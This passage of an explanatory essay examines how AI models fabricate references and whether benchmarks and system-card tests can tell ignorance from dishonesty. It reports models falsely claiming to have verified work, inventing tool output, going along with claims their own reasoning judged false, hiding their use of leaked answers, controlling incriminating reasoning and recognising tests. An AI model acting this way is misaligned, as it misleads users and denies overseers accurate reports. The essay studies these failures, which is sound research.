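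This doesn't necessarily mean that it gave more wrong answers than those 14. The next table shows three invented models answering 100 questions each.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 68 |
| B | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 36 |
| C | 40 | 18 | 42 | 30% | 22 |

Model A has twice model C's hallucination rate but gives fewer wrong answers, because it failed on only 20 questions while model C failed on 60. Model A's 20 are probably the hardest or most misleading, whereas model C's 60 include many easier ones. If a strong model's remaining errors tend to come from misleading associations, as some of the research on activations suggests, it may be less able to detect them than a weaker model is to detect its own.

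A high hallucination rate therefore shows that a model tends to answer instead of abstaining, but not why. The model may have believed its wrong answers, guessed, or had doubts that it didn't mention. AA-Omniscience has no neutral second question that could distinguish these cases. A user who wants references would probably get more real papers from a model like Fable 5 than from a cautious model, but Fable 5 would also be more likely to invent a paper when it couldn't remember one.

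The same split appears in Anthropic's own results, reported in June, from AA-Omniscience and three other closed-book tests. Mythos 5 had a much higher net score than Opus 4.8 on all four because it answered more questions correctly. Opus 4.8 had improved mainly by abstaining when uncertain, and it still gave the fewest wrong answers of the models compared on three of the four tests.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score (correct minus wrong answers) was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. A net score of 0.57 could mean anything from 57% correct with abstentions on the rest to 78.5% correct and 21.5% wrong with no abstentions, so two models with the same net score can differ greatly in how often they guess.

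### What the developers test

Anthropic says it trains Claude to avoid inventing "facts or sources". In its June card, it lists a fabricated citation as a factual hallucination and calls such hallucinations a "knowledge-calibration problem", meaning a poor match between a model's confidence and its knowledge. This definition assumes an answer to part of what the tests above are meant to find out. But Anthropic also puts lies told under pressure in the same group, so it doesn't treat every factual hallucination as an innocent mistake.

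The four factual tests cover recall in general and don't give a separate rate for references. The card also tests for "missing references", but these are things like attachments the user forgot to include.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's card for its November model, Mythos 5.2, which describes a biology exercise in which the model invoked literature "with only shallow contextual relevance". This is closer to a quotation error than to fabrication, and checking whether the works exist wouldn't catch it.

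OpenAI tests factual accuracy on past ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for errors. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. Users can only flag errors they notice, so this test probably misses most of the fabricated references that nobody looked up. It may also overstate how much new models have improved, because OpenAI chose conversations in which older models had made errors.

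### False premises

Anthropic's false-premise test is the closest of these to a study of fabricated references. It uses two kinds of question about something that doesn't exist. A direct question is "Does X exist?" and an indirect one is "How is X usually applied?", which assumes that it does. For the nonexistent JAMA Pediatrics article credited to Katherine Keyes, the direct question would be whether she wrote it, and the indirect one might be what it found about adolescents.

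*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of the false premises, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5. In the June results, Opus 4.8 did best and Mythos 5 came second, ahead of Mythos Preview.

In Anthropic's view, a model that rejects a premise when asked directly but accepts it when the user assumes it "is being dishonest". The published percentages don't measure how often this happens. They give the share of premises that a model rejected both ways, so the failures combine premises that it accepted both times with those that it accepted only in the indirect version. If a model has a 20% failure rate, those failures could all come from ignorance or all from inconsistency. A better measure of honesty would be how often a model accepts, in the indirect version, the premises that it rejects when asked directly.

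Even that measure might not show dishonesty. Someone asked what a paper found may start recalling findings without considering whether the paper exists. A model could do the same, particularly if the author's name is familiar enough to suppress a refusal.

### Claims of checks that never happened

False claims about checking are better evidence of misrepresentation than fabricated citations are. A model can report accurately whether it ran a search without having learned anything about the subject, because its context contains a record of the tools it has used.

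OpenAI tested this in two ways, both on tasks where models were especially likely to fail and without the instructions it normally adds to discourage deception. In coding tasks, it counted misleading final reports, including false claims that the model had completed or verified something. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol wrote misleading reports four times as often as Astra. OpenAI also gave the models tasks that would normally require a search when the search tool was unavailable, and counted the answers that didn't mention this. Sol gave such answers ten times as often as Astra.

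These ratios show a large improvement, but not how common the behaviour was in either model. The search test also counts two different failures. A model may answer from memory without mentioning the broken tool, which leaves out something important but isn't clearly misrepresentation. Or it may write "I searched and found five studies", which clearly is misrepresentation because it is a false statement about what the model did.

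Anthropic gave its models 500 prompts that asked them to run code, read a file or query a database when they had no tool for it. A response counted as a hallucination if it included made-up output and led the user to believe that the model had run a tool. Another 500 prompts referred to missing material. The table shows how often each model avoided making something up.

| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing material |
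|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |

Mythos 5 invented tool output in about 65 of the 500 cases. The prompts were unusually difficult because Anthropic had selected ones on which Opus 4.6 failed. Anthropic links the result to the model's record on factual questions. Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer, which helps when it knows the answer but leads to fabrication when something is missing.

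That inclination has limits. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the exact command for a software tool it had not seen in training, with no way to look it up, the model avoided a confident wrong answer every time. A model may recognise a completely unfamiliar tool more easily than a missing file.

False claims also occur in real work. Anthropic's June card describes a case in its own offices where Claude said it had tested work end to end when it had not. In September, the company reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task, based on about 4,100 simulated investigations.

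Anthropic classes invented tool output as a "self-awareness problem" rather than a lie. This may be right, since people who write up results often say that they checked them, and a model may copy that phrase along with the rest of the format. But if the model correctly reports that it ran no search when asked neutrally about the same session, it must have had the information. Both companies could easily add that follow-up question to their tests.

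### The case that the tests can detect dishonesty

Mythos 5.1's results on MASK are the best evidence that a model can hold information, use it and still assert the opposite. Its honesty rate was lower than that of the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts that steered the model into making claims it had said were false, such as that the moon landing was faked or aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claim was false, then went along with it because of the instructions and because it judged the response "low-harm".

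The experiments with GPT-4 couldn't show whether it ignored its information about fabricated titles or never used it. Here the model mentions the doubt in its reasoning before overriding it in its answer. If a model called a title doubtful in its reasoning and then presented it as real in its answer, that would be equally good evidence that it had misrepresented a reference.

One could object that Mythos 5.1 was playing a role and so wasn't lying, just as an actor who says the moon landing was faked isn't lying. This objection is fair when everyone can see the instructions, but weaker when a user sees only the answer and has no reason to think it is a performance.

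There is also evidence that a model's honesty can change without a change in its knowledge. Ren and colleagues improved models' honesty on MASK by intervening on their internal representations, which shouldn't teach them new facts. If the benchmark measured only what models know, the intervention probably wouldn't have helped.

Another Anthropic test varied how bad an admission would look. Claude models worked on problems whose answers were easy to leak, and the researchers examined the sessions in which a model had seen leaked information. When the system prompt described using that information as cheating, every model was less likely to mention in its final explanation that it had used it. Anthropic concludes that the models are less honest about actions labeled as cheating. Part of the effect may be innocent, because a model told that using a leak is cheating may try to ignore the leak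 and so have less to report. But when the prompt explicitly asked the model to report any leak, Mythos 5 failed to do so in around 25% of cases, which is hard to attribute to not knowing what was wanted.

In the vast majority of cases, the models admitted to seeing the leaks when a follow-up message asked about them, so they still had the information after leaving it out. These admissions are better evidence than an admission about a fabricated reference, because the researchers could confirm from the session that the model had seen the leak.

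### The case that they can't

All of these tests may fail to distinguish having information from asserting something contrary to one's beliefs. A model could reject a title it wrote every time someone asks about it, yet not have doubted the title while writing it, much as people call a colleague by the wrong name even though they know the right one.

The pressure test doesn't fully solve this problem, because pressure could make a model skip a check that it would otherwise have made. Similarly, a proofreader with an hour to check a long document will miss more errors than one with a day, without being dishonest. If the model skipped checks under pressure, fabrication would rise while the neutral answers stayed the same, and the result would look exactly like misrepresentation. The six references that reappeared under pressure in the example could be explained this way.

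A model's written reasoning could distinguish ignorance from misrepresentation, since a model that skipped checking a citation would express no doubt about it. But written reasoning is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what the reasoning contains. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among the best at such control of the models it has tested. The absence of doubt in a model's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model had none, although an explicit doubt is still as strong evidence as before.

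Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal states during Anthropic's behavioural audit. The analysis linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice or action in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

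A model that recognises the pressure scenario as an honesty test may behave better than it would with a real user, so the test would underestimate misrepresentation. If it recognises the neutral question as a check for hallucinations, it may reject works it doesn't doubt, so the test would overestimate misrepresentation. Asking about real references helps detect the second error but not the first.

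For closed-book references, these objections seem strong enough that a tester shouldn't call any single fabrication a lie based on the neutral question and the pressure test. A pattern across many references is better evidence, particularly if the model sometimes expresses doubt about them in its reasoning. The objections are much weaker when a model falsely claims to have checked a reference, because the relevant fact is in its context when it writes the claim.

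The model's awareness of being tested is probably the easiest of these problems to reduce. To predict how Astra would behave in use, OpenAI gave it more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's earlier work with Codex, its coding agent, and looked for misconduct. Testers could similarly use real requests for sources. They could leave the requests unchanged, except for sometimes adding a line that lets the model give fewer references, and ask the neutral questions only afterwards, in separate sessions.

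## What search and automatic checking change

Most chatbots can now search the web or a database before they answer. This step, which researchers call retrieval, makes fabricated references less common. It also changes what a bad reference reveals about a model, because ignorance is a weaker explanation when the model could have checked whether the paper exists.

### How a model with search writes a reference

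The process usually has four steps:

1. The model decides whether to search.
2. It writes a query, and a search engine returns a list of pages with short extracts.
3. The model opens some of the pages, which adds their text to its context.
4. It writes a claim and attaches a reference.

In the last step, the model still produces the reference one token at a time. Unless the developer's software copies the link and other details straight from the page, the model can include information that does not appear there.

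Errors can also enter earlier. The model may not search at all. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of 1,140 chatbot answers about mental health, found that 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers had no citations, compared with 0.3% of Perplexity's. ChatGPT may have searched for some of those answers without citing what it found. A search may also turn up the wrong page, such as a different paper with a similar title. Or the model may find the right page and still fill in the details from memory.

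Finally, the reference may be accurate but the source may not support the claim. One reason is that a model can write a claim from memory and cite a page afterwards, much as some authors cite papers they haven't consulted. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss, who traced this process inside a model with retrieval. They found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

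### Links that never existed

Rao and colleagues measured how often models with search cite web pages that don't exist. They collected about 23,000 links from ten systems' answers to 100 research questions, and another 168,021 from three models' answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields. A program tried to open each link and, if it was dead, looked for an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. An archived copy showed that the link had once worked. The researchers counted dead links without an archived copy as hallucinated.

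For each of the ten systems, between 5% and 18% of links were dead, and between 3% and 13% had apparently never existed. The table shows five of the systems, including two deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports.

| System | Dead links | Never archived | Archived earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
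| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two agents, and Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than ordinary models did on average.

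Four smaller sets of links from OpenAI models together contained about 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If the models had copied their links from search results, a few should have led to real pages that had since gone offline. The models probably wrote at least some of the links from memory.

When a model invents a link, the cited work may still exist at another address, which would make the mistake a bibliographic error rather than a fabricated reference. The archive is also incomplete, so some links that Rao and colleagues counted as hallucinated may have led to real pages that it never saved. The researchers call their figures lower bounds, but this problem would make them too high.

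The researchers then gave three models their link-checking tool, urlhealth. The models answered 435 questions and could correct their links before finishing.

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool | Unclassified with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

This is a large improvement, but the tool could not classify many links (last column) because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in an ordinary browser, 11% were dead. If that share applies to all three models, about 1% to 3% of their final links were dead, rather than under 1%. GPT-5.1 also cited only 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the main test, so it may have improved partly by leaving out doubtful links.

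### Details that a search should have settled

A reference with a working link can still have other details wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested whether models with search can report a paper's details correctly. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for a BibTeX entry for each, which stores the reference as labelled fields. Because every request named a real paper, the test mainly measured bibliographic errors.

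The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. The next table compares the most cited papers from 2010 to 2022 with papers from 2025 and 2026.

| Field | All papers | Highly cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
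| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |

Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from a different work or version. Only 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries clearly described the wrong paper, although a user with a vaguer request would probably get the wrong paper more often.

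All three models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so skipped searches don't explain the poor results for those papers. The researchers suggest that a model often finds the right paper and then reconstructs its details from memory. This would explain why accuracy fell most where the models had the least to remember. But the researchers couldn't see where each field came from, and the same pattern would appear if the search results left out page numbers and DOIs for new papers.

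The researchers also tested a tool called clibib, which fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases without a model rewriting it. In one setup, the model searched the web and called the tool while writing its answer. In the other, a program fetched the record after the model answered, and the model corrected its entry against that record. The table shows the share of correct fields.

| Model | Search only | Model calls the tool | Separate lookup and correction |
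|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | Not tested | 94.9% |

The separate lookup raised the share of completely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when the model called the tool itself.

The researchers attribute the advantage to separating the search from the correction, but it may also come from how papers were looked up. The program in the second arrangement seems to have used the web address or DOI in the researchers' records, whereas a model calling the tool had to find the right identifier first. A user who remembers only a title might not see the same gain.

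A more thorough solution is to stop the model from writing the record at all. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) argues that connecting a model to a database isn't enough, because the model can still corrupt the details as it processes the results. According to the BibTeX study, Szeider tested this with vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers. Exporting records directly from a database gave 82.7% perfect entries, compared with 28.2% for a model using web search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that retrieval should supply the full record instead of letting the model complete it, because the models it tested often named a real paper but got the authors wrong.

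### Whether the source supports the claim

A citation can have every detail right and still be attached to a claim its source doesn't support, and this seems to be the main weakness of models with search. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A program did the first check and a language model did the other two.

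| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links will therefore find real pages on the right subject and may wrongly conclude that the report is reliable.

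When Onweller and colleagues let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models had trouble keeping track of so many sources. The reports may also have become more ambitious, because a model can make more claims, and more specific ones, after 100 searches than after two.

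Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, provide some evidence for the first explanation. They studied three open-source deep research systems, which each divide the work among several model-run programs called agents. Some agents search and summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an agent called the orchestrator assembles the final report. For a sample of sentences, the researchers checked whether each agent's output followed from its input and kept the necessary citations.

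Agents that worked on one document at a time were the most reliable, with errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of their output. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, extracts from single pages had an error rate of 3.8%, but summaries that combined several pages had errors in 62.0% of sentences. Models seem to mismatch facts and citations when they merge sources.

Cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation in AI-Q's finished reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. Not all of the failures were inventions. About 70% of AI-Q's errors were missing or incomplete citations, so the system often had a source but failed to cite it properly. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original pages. The errors were more serious in TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. About 95% of them were unsupported claims, and the system often cited a real source for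 a statistic it had invented.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of questions. Giving it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes raised the share to 69.7%. Both gains are only slightly larger than the standard error of each figure (about 3 to 4 points), so they are encouraging but not conclusive.

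In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without search. They held 950 conversations with each model about law, research, medicine and programming, and asked for citations. Outside programming, a claim failed if its reference was wrong or if the source didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 60% of claims without search and about 30% with it. Many of the claims that still failed with search cited a real source that didn't support them. For example, a model correctly cited a paper introducing a set of test questions but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper emphasises that their answers should not change over time.

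### How models compare with human authors

The human figures come from Baethge and Jergas's review of medical papers. The table sets them beside several results for models with search.

| Who cited | Share that failed | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Medical authors | 8.0% | Major quotation errors |
| Medical authors | 16.9% | All quotation errors |
| AI-Q | 12.4% | Citations that didn't help support their sentence |
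| Claude Opus 4.5, Onweller and colleagues | 23.2% | Any fact not supported by the page |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Fan and colleagues | About 30% | Wrong reference or unsupported content |
| GPT-5 Mini, Onweller and colleagues | 61.1% | Any fact not supported by the page |

AI-Q appears to do about as well as people, but only because this measure leaves out claims with no citation and gives credit for partial support. AI-Q scores 58.7% for supported claims on another measure, which penalises uncited sentences. The table omits that score because studies of human quotations don't check uncited sentences.

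The comparison is biased against the models in some ways. Medical authors choose their own claims and have months to revise them, whereas Fan and colleagues deliberately asked about niche subjects. Onweller and colleagues' program also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, so it may have marked some citations wrong because of claims they were not meant to support.

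However, model graders may miss errors that people would catch. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked claims that a language model had already graded. They agreed with the model on 69% of the claims, and in 85% of the disagreements the model had accepted a claim that the researcher considered not fully supported. In an example from *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a citation gave the difference between two datasets as 300 annotations. The model grader correctly calculated 278 but accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation". Fan and colleagues' grader was more reliable. It agreed with people on 87.9% of judgements about content, close to the 92.5% on which the two people agreed with each other.

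Claude Opus 4.5's error rate was between 1.4 and 3.8 times the human rate, depending on which figures are compared. Models like it probably cited sources that didn't support their claims more often than medical authors do. Still, this gap is much smaller than the one for fabricated references, which closed-book models produced more than 100 times as often as published authors.

### Checks that need no database

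Some checks use only the references themselves. Naser tested three: whether several models name the same work, whether one model names it repeatedly, and whether the wording of the reference looks like that of a real one.

| Check | Real among those kept | Real among those discarded |
|---|---|---|
| At least three models name the work | 95.6% | 16.5% of those named by one model, 87.4% of those named by two |
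| One model names it in at least two of three runs | 88.9% | 28.6% |

The right-hand column shows that both rules discard real references. Requiring three models to name a work discards works named by only two, nearly nine in ten of which were real. Requiring repetition discards references that appeared only once, more than a quarter of which were real. The true losses are probably larger, because these figures use Naser's strict matching threshold.

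Agreement between related models is also weaker evidence that a paper exists than agreement between models from different developers. Naser measured the overlap between two models' lists by dividing the number of titles they shared by the number of distinct titles across both lists. Most pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 0.54.

Another risk is that models could agree on a fabricated work because it has entered the literature and their training text. This doesn't seem to be common yet. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found that models rarely reproduced parts of fabrications already in circulation and usually invented different ones.

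A bigger problem is that agreement favours famous papers, which every model can recall, while only one model may recall an obscure paper. The typical real paper in Naser's study had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) suggests that experts choose differently. It compared the papers chosen by models and by eight experts across 53 prompts. Every model's choices showed more shared favourites than chance would produce, but the experts' showed no sign of this. The sample is small, and choosing papers in an experiment isn't the same as citing them. Agreement between models is good evidence that a paper exists, but if they share preferences that experts don't, it is poor evidence that the paper is the best one to cite.

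Naser's third check was the classifier with an area under the ROC curve of 0.876. It used 27 features of a reference's text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. Fabricated references had fewer authors on average (1.81 against 2.07), and 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. A real paper by one author would therefore look more suspicious than one by a large team, though single-author papers are normal in many fields.

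The classifier was much less accurate on some models it hadn't seen in training, with an area of 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. It could help decide which references to look up first. But since free databases can show directly whether a reference exists, there is little reason to reject one because of any of these three checks.

### What search does to the test

References suited the test of honesty because anyone could check whether a work existed. Search makes that check less useful, because a model may cite only real works and still attach them to claims they don't support. A count of fabricated references will then miss most of the errors. Checking whether a work supports a claim is also slow. Fan and colleagues' two annotators needed around ten hours to judge a little over 120 claims, because they had to understand the papers first.

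When a model uses search, testers can see which pages were in its context when it wrote a reference. With a closed-book model, they have to infer what information it had from its answers to other questions. If a page gave the correct title and the model wrote a different one, ignorance is a poor explanation. The model may still have been careless rather than dishonest, since having a page in context doesn't mean that the model used it.

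The record can also show that a model was not to blame. Hirsch and colleagues traced one false claim to an agent that summarised search results. Two other agents passed the claim on faithfully. The orchestrator that wrote the final report had no sign that anything was wrong, much like an author who trusts a faulty review article. It makes little sense to ask whether such a system lied without asking which agent had the relevant information.

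A model that could have searched but didn't is harder to judge, because skipping a search can be reasonable. In the BibTeX study, GPT-5 answered 49 requests without searching, and 48 of them were for highly cited papers, which made up only 42% of the sample. It got 85.1% of the fields right. GPT-5 therefore seems to have had some ability to recognise when it needed to search. If a model with this ability presents an obscure paper as real without searching, the case for blame is stronger than for a closed-book model, which had no way to check.

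Giving a false citation without using an available search tool is closer to negligence than to lying, because the model may have been confident and wrong. A tester could look for evidence of dishonesty by asking neutral questions about the same papers in fresh sessions, with search turned off. If the model usually searches for papers it is unsure about, but sometimes skips the search and asserts them anyway, it probably had a reason to check and a way to do so. The evidence of dishonesty is stronger if the model also claims to have checked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a comparable case outside citations, in which the model wrote that an equation had been verified although it knew this was false.

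Search can't help when no suitable source exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses unanswerable questions because no citation could be correct. With search turned on, such questions would be a particularly clear test of honesty. The record would show that the model had searched and found nothing, and an honest answer would report that. If the model instead presented a reference that wasn't in its results as something it had found, it would be misrepresenting the search, even if the work existed.

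## Training models to leave out references they do not know

A model that has no search tool, or has searched and found nothing, can avoid fabricating a reference only by leaving it out. Whether it does so depends on its training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains a base model to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer uses example answers and rewards to turn the base model into a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining creates a tendency to state falsehoods, and that post-training fails to remove it because of how developers grade their models.

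### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model which predicts text well must produce some falsehoods, even if its training text contains no errors. Their proof assumes that the model is close to calibrated, which here means that it produces each kind of statement about as often as that kind occurs in ordinary text.

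The argument is easiest to follow with birthdays:

1. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has never seen.
2. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model.
3. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays it hasn't seen.
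4. It can't tell which of these are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Nearly all of that 20% goes to false birthdays.

The general result is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms.

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as possible falsehoods outnumber facts. The result also assumes that no unseen fact is far more likely to be true than the others.

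The theorem holds even if the model can recognize that a statement is false. Kalai and Vempala consider it consistent with experiments like those of Agrawal and colleagues, in which models could often identify references they had made up. They write that even an ideal system should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. A base model's fabrications are poor evidence of either ignorance or dishonesty, because the model is continuing a document, not stating beliefs.

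### Why publications should be an exception

Kalai and Vempala argue that nothing in the statistics forces language models to invent paper titles. Like a birthday, a title can't be worked out from a rule. But people publish in order to be noticed, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. Only papers from the last day or so should appear just once.

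This reading of the theorem seems right, and the evidence on real models supports it. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 still made many mistakes on papers with about 90 citations. Those papers had almost certainly appeared many times in its training text, so the mistakes must have another cause.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity leads models to fabricate citations, since their parameters have to store much besides article titles. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the problem is how poorly neural networks represent references. A plain database of titles, built from the same training text, would be more reliable.

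An example from Niimi fits this explanation. GPT-4.1 was asked for papers on a method of analysing customers' purchases and cited a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, whose title begins "RFM and CLV". The article doesn't exist, but some of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal appear in real publications. The model had stored the pieces without a reliable record of which belonged together.

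A model may be ignorant of a paper because its training text never mentioned it, which is likely for very new work. For most other papers, the text more likely contained the reference, but the model failed to store it in a usable form. Such a model may still have partial information that could help it detect a false combination of details, so a paper's obscurity doesn't rule out misrepresentation.

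### Generating and recognising

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to other kinds of error by comparing two tasks. One is to generate valid statements. The other is to sort a mixture that is half valid statements and half randomly chosen plausible falsehoods. Any language model can act as a sorter if we accept the statements to which it gives a probability above a set threshold. Its error rates on the two tasks then satisfy

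*G* ≥ 2*S* − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *G* is the share of generated statements that are false and *S* is the share of the mixture that the model sorts wrongly. *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid statements and plausible falsehoods, and *δ* measures miscalibration. The threshold is 1/*E*.

A model that never generated a falsehood would give every falsehood a probability of zero, so it would reject all of them when sorting. A model that sorts badly must therefore also generate badly. If it sorts 10% of the mixture wrongly and the last two terms are small, at least 20% of what it generates is false. For references, *V*/*E* should be tiny because there are far more plausible titles than real ones.

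The inequality holds in only one direction. A model that perfectly sorts true statements from false ones could still generate falsehoods, so the theory allows for models that fabricate references they could have recognised as false.

Kalai and colleagues also allow for a model that never hallucinates. They describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The program is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but that doesn't matter to its users. Post-training can move a model in the same direction by making it abstain more often than the people who wrote its training text did.

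### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth could rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a falsehood.

Suppose a model has a reference in mind that has a 30% chance of being real. Under ordinary grading, giving the reference earns 0.3 points on average and leaving it out earns 0, so the model should always give it. If the grader subtracts *L* points for an error, the expected score for a reference with probability *p* of being real is

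*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

With a penalty of 3, the same reference has an expected score of 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8, and leaving it out is better. The model should give a reference only if *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the reference is real | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
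|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The same calculation applies to a list. Suppose a user asks for five references, and the model has three with a 95% chance of being real and two with a 30% chance. Without a penalty for fabricated references, listing all five earns 3.45 points on average, and listing only the best three earns 2.85. With a penalty of 3 points for each fabricated reference, listing all five earns −1.2 on average, and listing only the best three earns 2.4.

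Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can decide whether to guess or abstain. They tested the effect of grading on four models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that are not about references. In one condition, the models answered each question directly. In another, each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The published scores imply the following results.

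| Model | Correct, simple answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, simple answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than correct ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would therefore have a reason not to use it. The check is worthwhile for all four models if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a correct one.

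Telling the models about the penalty also helped. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The models adjusted to the penalty but remained overconfident, which suggests that changing the instructions is not enough.

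The grading account also explains how a guess can mislead someone who didn't ask for one. A person who asks for five papers doesn't know that the model is answering as if it were taking an exam with no penalty for errors.

### Objections to the grading account

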